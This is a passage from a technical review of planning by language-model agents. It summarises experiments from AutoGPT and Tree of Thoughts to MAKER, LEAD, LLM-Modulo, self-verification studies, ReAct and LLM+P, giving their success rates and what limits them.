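| AutoGPT with GPT-3.5 | 12.0% | 7.5% |
| AutoGPT with Vicuna, a small open model | 0% | 0% |
| Imitation program | 22.7% | 30.6% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4, plus one suggestion per step from the imitation program | 30.0% | 51.5% |

In WebShop, GPT-4's lead over the imitation program amounts to less than one purchase in 50 requests. Its lead in ALFWorld is substantial, especially since it had only 35 steps per game while the imitation program had 50.

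Without a proper goal test, the agents often treated tasks as complete when they had failed. GPT-3.5 treated 87% of the household games as complete but had succeeded in only about 8% of those. GPT-4 bought something for 68% of the shopping requests, and about a third of its purchases were right.

AutoGPT also became known for getting stuck in loops, attempting the same subtask over and over. Developers blamed its memory, because the model could not keep track of what it had already done. The imitation program had a similar problem in one household game, where it spent nearly all its steps going to the same shelf. Its suggestions misled GPT-3.5, whose score fell from 7.5% to 3.0%. GPT-4 rejected about 85% of them and did slightly better than it had without them.

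Yang and colleagues did not run the same models without the loop, so their results do not show how much the loop contributed. The large gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in the same scaffold suggests that the model mattered more, though both models are long out of date.

### How small errors add up

Even with a perfect list of subtasks, an agent can fail by getting one of them wrong. If each step succeeds with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, then a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to give the length H at which a system succeeds with a chosen probability s:

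H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per step, an agent has a 50% chance (s = 0.5) of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, that length rises to about 693 steps.

Critics use this formula to argue that errors accumulate, but Sinha and colleagues point out that it also means halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a system can finish. An improvement in accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would hardly be noticeable on a test of short questions, yet it would let a system finish tasks ten times as long.

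The formula assumes that p stays constant and that the system never corrects a mistake. Real agents can fix their errors, which helps, but their accuracy can also change as the task goes on.

### Carrying out a given plan

To measure execution alone, Sinha and colleagues gave models a task that requires no choices, because the plan is supplied as a series of words. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of many common five-letter words. On each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

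Nearly all the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in the main test got the first step right almost every time. But without written reasoning, even the best of them, with 32 billion parameters, made a mistake by the fifteenth turn in more than half the runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, which the simple formula does not allow for.

The researchers suspected that the models' earlier mistakes were causing later ones. To test this, they replaced the models' past answers with made-up ones and varied the share that were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more often the models were wrong on turn 100. Much larger models, with over 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect on that turn when the history was correct, but they too got worse when it contained errors. A plausible explanation is that training to predict text teaches a model to continue in the same manner,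 so a history full of wrong answers makes another more likely.

Reasoning models did not have this problem. The Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were just as accurate on turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers rather than likely ones, or because the models, judging by their traces, worked out each turn without looking back at their earlier answers. Showing an ordinary model only the last few turns also helped.

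The effect probably also occurs in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' annotated descriptions of failed agent runs, looking for agents that kept repeating or building on an earlier mistake. They estimate that this happened in about 48% of the failures in ALFWorld and 33% of those in WebShop, though such judgements are subjective.

They also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single answer while being right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 could add 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without written reasoning, even the largest models tested failed to add more than six.

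They argue from this that failures on long puzzles, such as those in Apple's Tower of Hanoi tests, come from execution, since the models clearly know the plan. That fairly answers anyone who takes those failures as proof that the models cannot find a method, but it doesn't settle whether the failures count against planning. To list moves correctly, a model has to work out the position each move would lead to, and a planner has to do the same for every alternative it considers. A model that loses track of the discs after 100 moves would also lose track of them when comparing two plans of that length.

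### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) presented a system called MAKER in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. It solved a Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training.

MAKER gives each move to a separate call. The prompt contains the puzzle's rules, a method for solving it, the previous move and the current position of the discs. The model outputs the next move and the resulting position, and the scaffold passes that position to the next call. No call includes the earlier history, so old mistakes can't mislead the model.

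The scaffold also collects several answers for each move and accepts one when it is ahead of every other answer by k votes. If each answer is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the accepted answer is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

GPT-4.1 mini got roughly one answer in a thousand wrong, so without voting its chance of completing a million moves would be practically zero. If an answer must lead by three votes to be accepted, the formula gives about one error in a billion moves, and the chance of finishing without a mistake is about 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, which keeps the cost manageable. Asking for more moves in each call would be far worse, because answers would count as votes for the same option only if their whole sequences matched.

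This works only if the errors are largely independent. Meyerson and colleagues therefore discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since the reasoning behind them had often gone wrong. One move still needed 18 votes. In two of the wrong answers the researchers published, the model treated the bottom disc on a peg as the top one.

Meyerson and colleagues, not the model, divided the work and supplied the method. They made each move a subtask and put this rule in every prompt: if the last move did not involve the smallest disc, move that disc one peg clockwise; otherwise, make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disc in place. They say they were testing execution, not what they call insight. They chose this rule because models suggest it most often when not given one, so a model could probably have supplied it, though none did in this experiment.

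MAKER is evidence against the claim that errors must ruin any long process built on language models. A small model correctly predicted the next position, which is part of planning, a million times in a row, with only its own other answers to correct it. But a fixed rule determined every move, as in Apple's Hanoi tests, so MAKER is not evidence that a model can plan a million steps ahead.

In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues also had the model choose the subtasks. GPT-4.1 mini split multiplications of large numbers into simpler problems, voted on the proposed splits, and combined the results. With enough votes, it solved all the five-digit problems and 95% of the six-digit ones. The model did decompose the task itself, but long multiplication is easy to decompose because schoolbooks explain how to do it and, unlike in the three-block problem, working out one part never undoes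 another.

### Moves that voting cannot fix

When the model is usually wrong, so that p is below one half, more votes make the wrong answer more certain. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found that this happens in Checkers Jumping, another puzzle from Apple's study. Two groups of n pieces face each other in a row and have to swap sides by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The prompt again included the method for solving the puzzle.

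In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 discs, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on any move. In Checkers Jumping, most moves were just as easy, but in larger puzzles the model got a few of them wrong more than half the time. When each move is a separate call, one such move is enough to ruin the run, because the next call receives a wrong position and no history that would reveal the error.

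The proposed remedy, LEAD, restores a little context. The model first generates the next move several times, and the scaffold accepts the move if all the replies agree. If they disagree, the model writes out sequences of eight moves, some starting from the current position and others from the one before it. Each sequence counts as a vote for the move it contains at the disputed point, and voting continues until one move leads by three. A wrong move often leads to trouble a few moves later, so a model that continues past it has a chance to detect and correct it.

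The table gives the share of puzzles GPT-5.2 solved at low reasoning effort.

| Pieces on each side | Moves needed | One call per move | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, the model nearly always solved the puzzle with 16 pieces but never solved the shorter one with 15. Success depends on whether the puzzle contains a move that this model gets wrong. If every move were equally risky, success would fall steadily with length. The difficult moves differed between models, so they are probably not hard in themselves, and a mix of models might avoid many of them. LEAD was not always better than voting, as Qwen3-235B solved every puzzle with 14 pieces by voting but only 84% with LEAD.

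Smaller subtasks are therefore not always more reliable. An isolated model call can't be affected by earlier errors, but it also lacks the information needed to detect them. LEAD judges a move partly by its consequences, as a planner does, but only to apply a known method correctly.

### Whole projects

In the experiments with supplied plans, people had already done the hardest part of the job. Commercial agents get much less help. They still use AutoGPT's basic cycle, in which the model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. However, the models are far better, and developers have used reinforcement learning to train many of them to work this way.

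*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests such agents on real freelance projects, counting how often their finished work is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of the projects. Just over a year later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

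A freelance client describes what to deliver and lets the contractor decide how to do it. An agent that succeeds has therefore divided the work itself, into pieces that fit together well enough for someone to accept the result. This is much better evidence of planning than carrying out a million supplied moves. The evidence is still indirect, because the score covers only the finished product. Many freelance projects resemble earlier ones, so an agent could complete some of them by following a familiar routine. The best agent on the index still fell short of professional quality on more than half the projects.

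Researchers also measure agents' progress by how long the tasks they complete would take a skilled person. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that the length of software tasks leading agents could complete with a 50% success rate had been doubling about every seven months. By late 2026, agents often finished tasks that would take a person a day or more.

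Suppose such a task takes an agent 1,000 actions. If any mistake made the task fail, the agent would need to get each action right 99.93% of the time to have an even chance of success. Agents probably aren't that accurate, and in software they don't have to be, because they can run the program, read the error message and undo the last change. Much of the progress may come from getting better at correcting mistakes this way, which AutoGPT's loop allowed but GPT-4 did poorly. If so, these results would carry over less well to work where mistakes are hard to detect or impossible to reverse.

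### Teams of agents

The largest projects of 2026 used many agents at once. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how dozens of agents working under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. In October, Axiom Math (2026) announced a larger proof in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. Dozens of agents, directed by its staff, took 24 days to produce a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof fills about 15,000 pages.

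Mathematicians had already done much of the decomposition. A published proof breaks a theorem into smaller results, called lemmas, and shows which depend on which. People also chose the goals and directed the agents. The agents still had considerable work to do, because a published proof skips many steps that must be spelled out for a computer. To fill such a gap, an agent has to find a sequence of valid steps from what is known to the statement it is trying to prove, which is itself a planning problem.

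These projects also had two things that AutoGPT and BabyAGI lacked. Every agent had access to an exact record of the current state, in the growing body of checked mathematics, and the proof checker tested whether the pieces fit together by rejecting any proof that relied on a lemma in a form nobody had proved. Mathematics also avoids the interference found in the three-block problem, where moving B can undo the work on A. A lemma stays proved whatever the other agents do, as long as nobody changes the definitions it uses.

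That makes proofs unusually well suited to a large team, so success with them is weaker evidence about jobs whose parts interfere, such as reorganising a company. But the agents could not simply follow the published plan. Axiom Math's project exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, and a person or an agent had to work around each one before the checker would accept a finished proof.

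## Search programs and plan checkers around the model

Planning systems can use a language model to supply guesses and an ordinary program to explore the possibilities or check the results. A proof checker plays a similar role. It never suggests a step, but it lets agents guess freely because a bad guess wastes only time. A reasoning model can write out a search in its trace, but in these planning systems a program keeps the record of what it has tried.

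### Tree of Thoughts

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, had GPT-4 build solutions in small steps while a program decided which partial solutions to keep. Their main test was the arithmetic puzzle Game of 24. For the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, the search runs like this:

```
kept = {4, 9, 10, 13}
repeat 3 times:
    model:    propose calculations for each kept set of numbers
    model:    rate each result "sure", "maybe" or "impossible"
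    program:  keep the 5 best-rated results and drop the rest
model: write the best-rated branch as one expression
```

One successful branch is 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24. The model rates a result by trying a few quick combinations or checking whether the remaining numbers are too small or too large. The table gives GPT-4's scores on 100 fairly hard games.

| Method | Games solved |
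|---|---|
| Chain of thought, one attempt | 4% |
| Chain of thought, most common answer of 100 | 9% |
| Chain of thought, any of 100 attempts correct | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping 1 result per step | 45% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping 5 results per step | 74% |

About 60% of the single attempts went wrong at the first calculation. Keeping five results protects against this. The full search also generated fewer tokens per game than 100 separate attempts.

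Proposing good steps mattered more than rating them. The system solved 64% of the games when GPT-4 proposed steps and the weaker GPT-3.5 rated them, but 31% when the models swapped roles.

Yao and colleagues used a backtracking version for small crosswords. The program follows the most promising word until the model rates a remaining clue impossible to fill, then returns to an earlier board. It solved 4 of 20 puzzles, compared with 1 without backtracking. But the model sometimes rejected correct boards because it didn't recognise a rare word. A search that ignored these rejections reached the solutions to three puzzles that the normal search had failed to solve.

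The method has done less well on standard planning problems. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) tested it on 40 solvable tasks with four models that had no reasoning training. Three of the models scored lower with it, including GPT-4o, which fell from 57.5% to 42.5%, and it used about 22 times as many tokens as asking directly. With only 40 tasks, the drops could be due to chance, but there was no sign of a gain like the one in the Game of 24. One likely reason is that partial plans are harder to rate. In the Game of 24, the model looks at two or three numbers, but to rate a half-finished delivery plan, it must first work out where every truck and package is.

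### Reasoning via Planning

In *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023) had the model explicitly predict the state that follows each action. In their system, Reasoning via Planning, a program uses these predictions in a Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from Go programs.

The program repeats four operations. It follows the tree to a promising point, adds some of the moves available there, simulates what would happen next, and passes the resulting rewards back to the moves that led there. To decide which move a to follow from state s, it picks the one with the highest value of

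Q(s, a) + w √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

where Q is the estimated future reward, N(s) is the number of visits to the state, N(s, a) is the number of times the program has tried the move from there, and w sets how much it favours neglected moves. Suppose that in the Sussman anomaly the program has tried lifting B first eight times, with an estimated reward of 0.5, and lifting C first twice, with an estimated reward of 0.4. With w = 1, the values are about 1.04 for B and 1.47 for C, so it tries C next, although B has looked better so far.

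Hao and colleagues describe a similar Blocksworld case. Both the plain model and the search started with the part of the goal that blocks the other part. The plain model could not revise that choice, but the search tried other first moves and found a plan.

One experiment tested LLaMA-33B, an early Meta model, on problems with up to five blocks. With chain-of-thought prompting, it solved 2% of the problems that need four moves. Giving it ten attempts at each problem and counting any success raised this to only 7%, but ten rounds of tree search raised it to 86%. On six-move problems, it solved 42% with 20 rounds of search, about the same as GPT-4 without search.

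The program contributed a great deal to these results by listing the legal moves in each state and rewarding every goal condition that the predicted state met. The plain model had neither kind of help. The table shows how the two systems divide the four parts of planning.

| Part of planning | Tree of Thoughts in the Game of 24 | Reasoning via Planning in Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting | The model works out which numbers remain. | The model predicts which facts change, and the program updates the state. |
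| Comparing | The model proposes and rates steps, and the program keeps the best. | The program chooses what to explore, guided by its rewards and by how probable the model finds each move. |
| Checking | The model judges whether 24 is still possible. | The program allows only legal moves and tests for the goal. |
| Revising during execution | Neither, since nothing is carried out. | Neither, since nothing is carried out. |

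The checks in Reasoning via Planning are only as reliable as the model's predictions. If the model wrongly predicts that A is clear, the program will list moves that are not really possible.

### The 2023 study behind the 12% figure

In 2023, critics of planning by language models often cited the finding that 12% of GPT-4's plans worked when it planned alone. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) reported this figure in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, after checking every plan with VAL, the standard plan checker. The figure is an average over quite different tests. GPT-4 solved about 34% of Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, and the average is lower partly because two of the four domains were Blocksworld with changed names.

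Many of the failures went beyond a missed precondition. When the researchers re-marked the Blocksworld plans, ignoring both preconditions and deleted facts, about 39% still didn't reach the goal. Further training on 1,000 solved Blocksworld problems brought the older GPT-3 to only 20%.

The same study also tested GPT-4 as an assistant. In one experiment, LPG, a classical planner that repairs flawed plans step by step, started from GPT-4's plans. In the other, VAL reported the errors in a failed plan, and GPT-4 tried again, up to 15 times. For the version with misleading names, the researchers renamed actions, for example changing "pick up" to "attack" and "unstack" to "feast".

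| | Blocksworld | Logistics | Blocksworld with misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone, one example in the prompt | 34% | 14% | 4% |
| LPG's search steps from an empty plan | 15.8 | 77.5 | 15.8 |
| LPG's search steps from a random plan | 20.1 | 144.4 | 20.5 |
| LPG's search steps from GPT-4's plan | 8.9 | 51.3 | 16.1 |
| Failed plans that GPT-4 corrected with VAL's help | 41 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 5 of 50 |

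The random plans, which were as long as GPT-4's, slowed the planner down, while GPT-4's plans cut its steps by a third or more where the names made sense. GPT-4's wrong plans therefore contained useful information. With misleading names, they were no better than an empty plan. GPT-4's plans also led LPG to longer solutions, averaging 10.8 actions in Blocksworld compared with 8.5 from an empty plan.

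VAL's feedback had a larger effect. The 41 corrected plans came from 50 problems that GPT-4 had already failed, so the 82% applies only to problems it failed at first. If those 50 are typical of its failures, GPT-4 with VAL would solve 34% of Blocksworld problems on its first attempt and 82% of the remaining 66% after feedback, or about 88% in all. The same calculation gives about 74% for Logistics.

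The 48 people who saw GPT-4's suggestions were not measurably more accurate or faster than the 49 who worked alone. Three of the 48 accepted a wrong suggestion.

### LLM-Modulo

In a 2024 position paper, Kambhampati and colleagues turned the experiment with VAL into a general design called LLM-Modulo. It is a loop:

1. The model guesses a plan from a description of the problem.
2. A set of critics tests the plan. Hard critics, such as VAL or a program that adds up a budget, check whether it is correct. Soft critics judge matters such as style and may themselves be language models.
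3. If every hard critic accepts the plan, the system returns it.
4. Otherwise, a controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the model guesses again.

If the hard critics are sound, the system never returns a bad plan, however poor the guesses are. But it finds a good plan only if the model eventually guesses one. The guarantee also depends on a correct description of the actions, which a language model helps to write and a human expert corrects. A critic may also do some of the planning itself by suggesting replacements for parts of the plan.

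Kambhampati and colleagues claim that language models "cannot plan themselves" but can help as sources of ideas and approximate knowledge. They say that enthusiasm for agents like AutoGPT comes from confusing acting with planning, since being able to call a tool does not mean that a series of calls will reach the goal. To show what the loop can do, they cite the 82% and 70% correction rates from the 2023 study. They also applied it to a travel-planning test on which GPT-3.5 Turbo had scored only 0.7% with the best earlier prompts. Automated critics and ten rounds raised performance about sixfold, but that is still only about 4%.

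The claim that models cannot plan fitted the models of the time. The best one tested, Claude 3 Opus, solved 59% of 600 Blocksworld problems without an example in the prompt, but none of the 600 versions with misleading names. Later results contradict the accompanying claim that the choice of model made little difference. On the 360 competition tasks that Corrêa and colleagues used, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 161, Gemini 3 Pro solved 233, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more than the best classical planner, all without critics or a second attempt. Gemini 3.1 Pro did only slightly worse when the names were hidden.

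The claim that models cannot plan without a checker is therefore out of date as a general statement. A verifier may still have been used in training, as in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026), which uses VAL's verdict as the reward.

The argument for sound critics is stronger, since even Gemini 3.1 Pro failed nearly a third of the tasks and a checker would catch its bad plans. Kambhampati and colleagues also concede that a classical planner is far more efficient on problems it can solve. They intend their loop for problems hard to express in a planner's language, such as planning a holiday with a budget and a list of preferences.

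### The arithmetic of guess-and-check

If a model guesses a correct plan with probability q, and a sound verifier checks k independent guesses, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

By this formula, even a poor guesser should do well with enough guesses. If q = 0.1, the chance of success is 79% with 15 guesses and more than 99% with 50.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, ran an experiment that tests the formula. They gave GPT-4 the same prompt repeatedly, without feedback, until a sound verifier accepted an answer. They used 100 problems of each type. In graph colouring, the model must colour the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same colour. The predictions below come from applying the formula to GPT-4's score with a single guess.

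| Task | One guess | Predicted for 15 guesses | Observed for 15 guesses | Observed for 25 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 40% | 99.95% | 68% | 72% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 93% | 40% | 44% |
| Game of 24 | 5% | 54% | 28% | 42% |
| Blocksworld with changed names | 4% | 46% | 9% | 14% |

The observed scores fall well short because q is not the same for every problem. An average of 40% could mean that the model has a 40% chance on each problem, or that it always solves 40% of them and never solves the rest. In the second case, further guesses would add nothing. Blocksworld seems to lie in between, since ten extra guesses raised the score by only four points. The Game of 24 results show the same thing. With 100 attempts at each game, a 4% chance of success per attempt would have produced a correct answer in 98% of games, but the model found one in 49%.

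Long plans are also harder because errors accumulate. If each step is right 90% of the time, a model needs about eight attempts on average to produce a correct 20-step plan, and nearly 38,000 to produce a correct 100-step plan. If a checker could identify each wrong step immediately, the model could complete the 100-step plan with only about 111 single-step guesses on average. This is why it helps to check partial plans, as tree search does.

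A checker such as VAL can identify an illegal step, but not a legal one that leads away from the goal. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), an outside program gave models only the valid moves in sliding puzzles, and no model solved any puzzles. GPT-5-mini made about 47 valid moves on average but ended up only about six moves closer to the goal. Most models began repeating earlier positions.

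### When the model checks its own plans

A sound verifier is not always available, so many systems have the model judge its own work. Their designers hope that checking a plan is easier than finding one. Kambhampati and colleagues doubt that this helps a model that mainly retrieves likely text, because the difficulty of a task should hardly affect how well such a model does it.

Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4 criticise its own answers and try again, up to 15 times. Its score fell from 16% to 2% in graph colouring, from 5% to 3% in the Game of 24, and from 4% to zero in Blocksworld with changed names, but it rose from 40% to 55% in ordinary Blocksworld.

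Self-checking can help only if the model accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. In graph colouring, GPT-4 accepted only 4% of the correct answers but 6.5% of the wrong ones. In ordinary Blocksworld, it accepted 85% of the correct plans and 19% of the wrong ones, which was good enough to be useful. Overall accuracy can hide this problem. In Blocksworld with changed names, GPT-4's verdicts were right 80% of the time, but only because most of the plans were wrong and it rejected nearly everything, including 100 of the 103 correct plans.

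Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, got much better results by telling the model exactly how to check its plans. For each action, the model had to look up the preconditions, test whether they held, and write down the resulting state. It also saw its earlier failed plans and their critiques. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on small Blocksworld problems rose from 49.8% to 89.3% when it took a vote among five checks. With a sound validator judging the plans instead, the score was only slightly higher, at 91.5%.

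On problems with up to seven blocks, self-checking raised the score from about 56% to 79.5% when the prompt told the model to verify every action. When the prompt asked only for a general step-by-step evaluation, the final score was 57.5%. So the model could apply the rules to a finished plan but did not do so reliably unless told to. The method did not improve Blocksworld scores for Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model.

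Gemini worked on the test problems without an outside verifier. For the 89.3% result, however, the prompt included worked examples of checking, and the researchers had made sure the verdicts in those examples agreed with a validator's. The examples probably mattered little, since Gemini did just as well without them on the larger problems.

An agent that acts as it goes has less opportunity to correct itself. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave agents a critic, a second call to the same model that reviewed each action before the agent took it. A single illegal action ended the task, which happened in 66% of tasks with the critic and 67% without it. The critic's rejections also used up so many turns that 15% of the attempts ran out of time. The critic had the same history as the agent and couldn't inspect the actual state, so it had no new information to help it catch the agent's mistakes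 about that state.

Reasoning models do much of their checking in the trace, often without instructions as detailed as those Gemini 1.5 Pro needed. Their high scores without outside help suggest that this checking often works. But the scores are based only on final plans, so they don't show how many good plans a model rejected.

Language models can fail to recognise that a planning problem has no solution. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, recognised only 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld problems. Their own models, which had no reasoning training, recognised 9% of the unsolvable tasks. A sound verifier can't identify these problems, because it may reject every plan it receives even when a valid plan exists. A classical planner can prove that no plan exists by searching every reachable state.

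### Telling informed guesses from blind ones

When a model and a search program solve a problem together, the search may account for nearly all of the success. This is a serious concern for the Game of 24 because the puzzles are so small. According to *Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023), four numbers allow nearly 13,000 different expressions, and an ordinary program could test them all in moments. Solving these puzzles with a checker is therefore impressive only if the model needs far fewer attempts than random guessing would. If ten of the 13,000 expressions were correct, a hundred random guesses would find one about 7% of the time. GPT-4 solved 49% of the games when given a hundred attempts at each, so its guesses were probably much better than random.

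The most direct control keeps the search program and replaces the model's proposals with random ones. The 2023 study did this by giving LPG random plans of the same length. A similar test of Reasoning via Planning would keep the list of legal moves and the rewards for goal conditions but make every move equally probable. Hao and colleagues report that the reward based on the model's probabilities was essential in Blocksworld, which suggests that these probabilities guided the search.

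A model that receives error messages also gets more attempts, so tests of feedback need to control for the extra attempts. Stechly and colleagues compared 15 rounds of feedback with 15 fresh guesses, using a sound verifier in both cases, and concluded that most of the gain came from having enough guesses and a reliable check. Their graph colouring results support this, since GPT-4 solved 37% of problems with error messages and 40% with fresh guesses. In ordinary Blocksworld, however, the content of the feedback mattered. GPT-4 solved 68% of problems with fresh guesses and 60% when told only that its last plan was wrong, but 87% when told the first mistake, so it must have used those messages to improve its plans. When the names in Blocksworld were changed, pointing out the first mistake raised no such gain, with 8% solved compared with 9% from fresh guesses.

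## Tools, code and external planners

In tree search and LLM-Modulo, a program calls a language model for guesses. A model can also call programs, which may do anything from opening a web page to finding a complete plan. How much planning the model still has to do depends on what the program returns. Some tools return the result of an action, so the model doesn't have to predict it. A classical planner returns a complete plan once the model has translated the problem into PDDL. The model can also write a program to solve every problem of a certain type.

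### Acting and looking

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) lets a model choose at each step between acting and writing a thought. An action brings back an observation. A thought changes nothing outside the model, but it stays in the text the model reads at the next step. The researchers prompted Google's PaLM with a few solved tasks they had written out in this format.

They tested it on ALFWorld, a game about household jobs that other researchers later used to test AutoGPT. In one game, the model had to put a clean knife on a countertop. It wrote that it needed to find a knife, clean it at the sink and put it on the countertop, and it listed the places where a knife was likely to be. It found one in the eleventh place it tried, noted that it needed to go to the sink next, and finished the job.

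A version without thoughts found the same knife in the second place it tried, but then it got stuck:

```
take knife 1 from countertop 2         (works)
go to countertop 1                     (works)
clean knife 1 with the sink            Nothing happens.
go to countertop 3, take knife 2       Nothing happens.
go to countertop 2, take knife 1       Nothing happens.
go to countertop 1, clean knife 1      Nothing happens.
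...
```

The model tried to clean something without first walking to the sink. The game's reply showed that cleaning had failed but not why, and the model repeated the same round of moves until the end of the record. Observing the result of an action can replace predicting it, but the model still has to work out why the action failed.

Over 134 games, the version with thoughts succeeded between 48% and 71% of the time, depending on the examples in the prompt. The best prompt without thoughts reached 45%. On 500 shopping requests in WebShop, thoughts raised success from 30.1% to 40.0%, while expert human shoppers reached 59.6%.

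Both versions saw the result of every action, so these figures measure the value of the thoughts. The question-answering tests better show the value of observing, because Yao and colleagues compared ReAct, which could search Wikipedia, with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, which could not. ReAct was better at judging whether claims were true (60.9% against 56.3%) and slightly worse on questions that combine several facts (27.4% against 29.4%). In a sample of wrong answers to the multi-fact questions, invented facts or reasoning explained 56% of the failures with chain of thought and none with ReAct. Reasoning errors explained 47% of the failures with ReAct, partly because it got stuck in loops, and 16% with chain of thought.

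### How much depends on the examples

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, asked why ReAct succeeded in ALFWorld. The original prompts always contained two solved tasks of the same type as the new one, so a model that had to heat something saw two examples of heating. Verma and colleagues changed the examples in several ways without changing the game.

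| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct | 27.6% | 44.7% | 23.3% | 56.6% |
| All thoughts moved to the beginning | 46.6% | 61.9% | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| Thoughts replaced by an uninformative phrase | 30.0% | 41.0% | 36.6% | 30.0% |
| Objects and places renamed with synonyms | 1.6% | 47.6% | 13.3% | 50.0% |
| One of the two examples from another type of task | 28.3% | 17.9% | 16.6% | 60.0% |
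| Both examples from another type of task | 1.6% | 5.2% | 0% | 6.6% |

The last row is the most damaging because all the task types share the same rules and many of the same actions. Heating an egg, for example, includes finding it, picking it up and carrying it. Someone who understood the examples could easily use them for a different task. But GPT-3.5 Instruct's score fell from 52% to 9% when it had to extend an example of moving one object to moving two. Verma and colleagues conclude that the models imitate the example closest to the new task.

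They also conclude that the content of the thoughts hardly matters. This fits the results for the GPT models but not for Claude 3 Opus, the strongest of the four, whose score fell from 56.6% to 30% when the thoughts contained no information. They never removed the observations, so the study does not test how much those contribute. The models also predate reasoning training, and developers have since trained many agents directly on acting and observing, which may make them much less dependent on examples.

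### When a mistake can be undone

An agent that can undo every action doesn't need to know in advance what an action will do. It can try the action, look at the result and go back, as people do in an unfamiliar maze. If it looks in the wrong cabinet, it wastes one move.

How soon a mistake becomes visible also matters. Suppose a task involves ten decisions with three options each. If the agent learns at once whether each choice was right, it needs at most 30 attempts. If it learns nothing until the end, it may have to try all 59,049 (3¹⁰) combinations. Acting and observing can therefore replace foresight when mistakes show up early and the agent can reverse them.

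Neither is true in Spanner, a planning competition domain described in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025). An agent walks along a corridor, picks up spanners and uses them to tighten nuts at a gate. Each spanner works only once, and the agent can't turn back. Suppose there are two loose nuts and two spanners, and the agent walks past the second spanner without picking it up. The move is legal, so no error message appears. The agent discovers the mistake at the gate, when it can no longer fix it. To avoid this, it has to work out beforehand that it will need the spanner and can't come back for it.

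Purchases can't be undone either, so the model has to compare products before it buys one. In one WebShop task, it had to buy a 16-pack of apple cinnamon banana chips for less than $50. Without writing out its thoughts, it opened the first result, a pack of 100 fruit crisps for $85, and bought it. When it wrote out its thoughts, it compared three results with the request, opened the most promising one, and found the right flavour and pack size for $12.99.

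Developers can make more of an agent's actions reversible, for example by having it work on a copy of the files or by holding its emails until a person approves them. The agent then has to foresee less, but somebody has to know in advance which actions need this protection.

### Handing the problem to a planner

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, used GPT-4 as a translator for a classical planner. One of their problems has five blocks:

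```
Start            Goal

 b5
 b3               b4
 b4               b1
 b2               b2       b3
 b1                        b5
```

When asked to solve the problem directly, GPT-4 gave six moves. It correctly put b5 on the table, b3 on b5, and b4 on the table. Its fourth move put b2 on b5, although b3 was already there. The planner's solution is the same except that its fourth move puts b2 on the table.

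In LLM+P, GPT-4 writes a problem file that lists the blocks, the starting facts and the goal. Its first attempt included a made-up fact, "empty", and left out that block b1 was on the table. When the prompt included one example of a translated problem, GPT-4 wrote a correct file. The planner found the plan, and GPT-4 can translate such plans into English.

The table shows the share of problems solved in seven domains with 20 problems each, counting any valid plan as a solution. In both columns, GPT-4 had an example from the same domain.

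| Domain | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with the planner |
|---|---|---|
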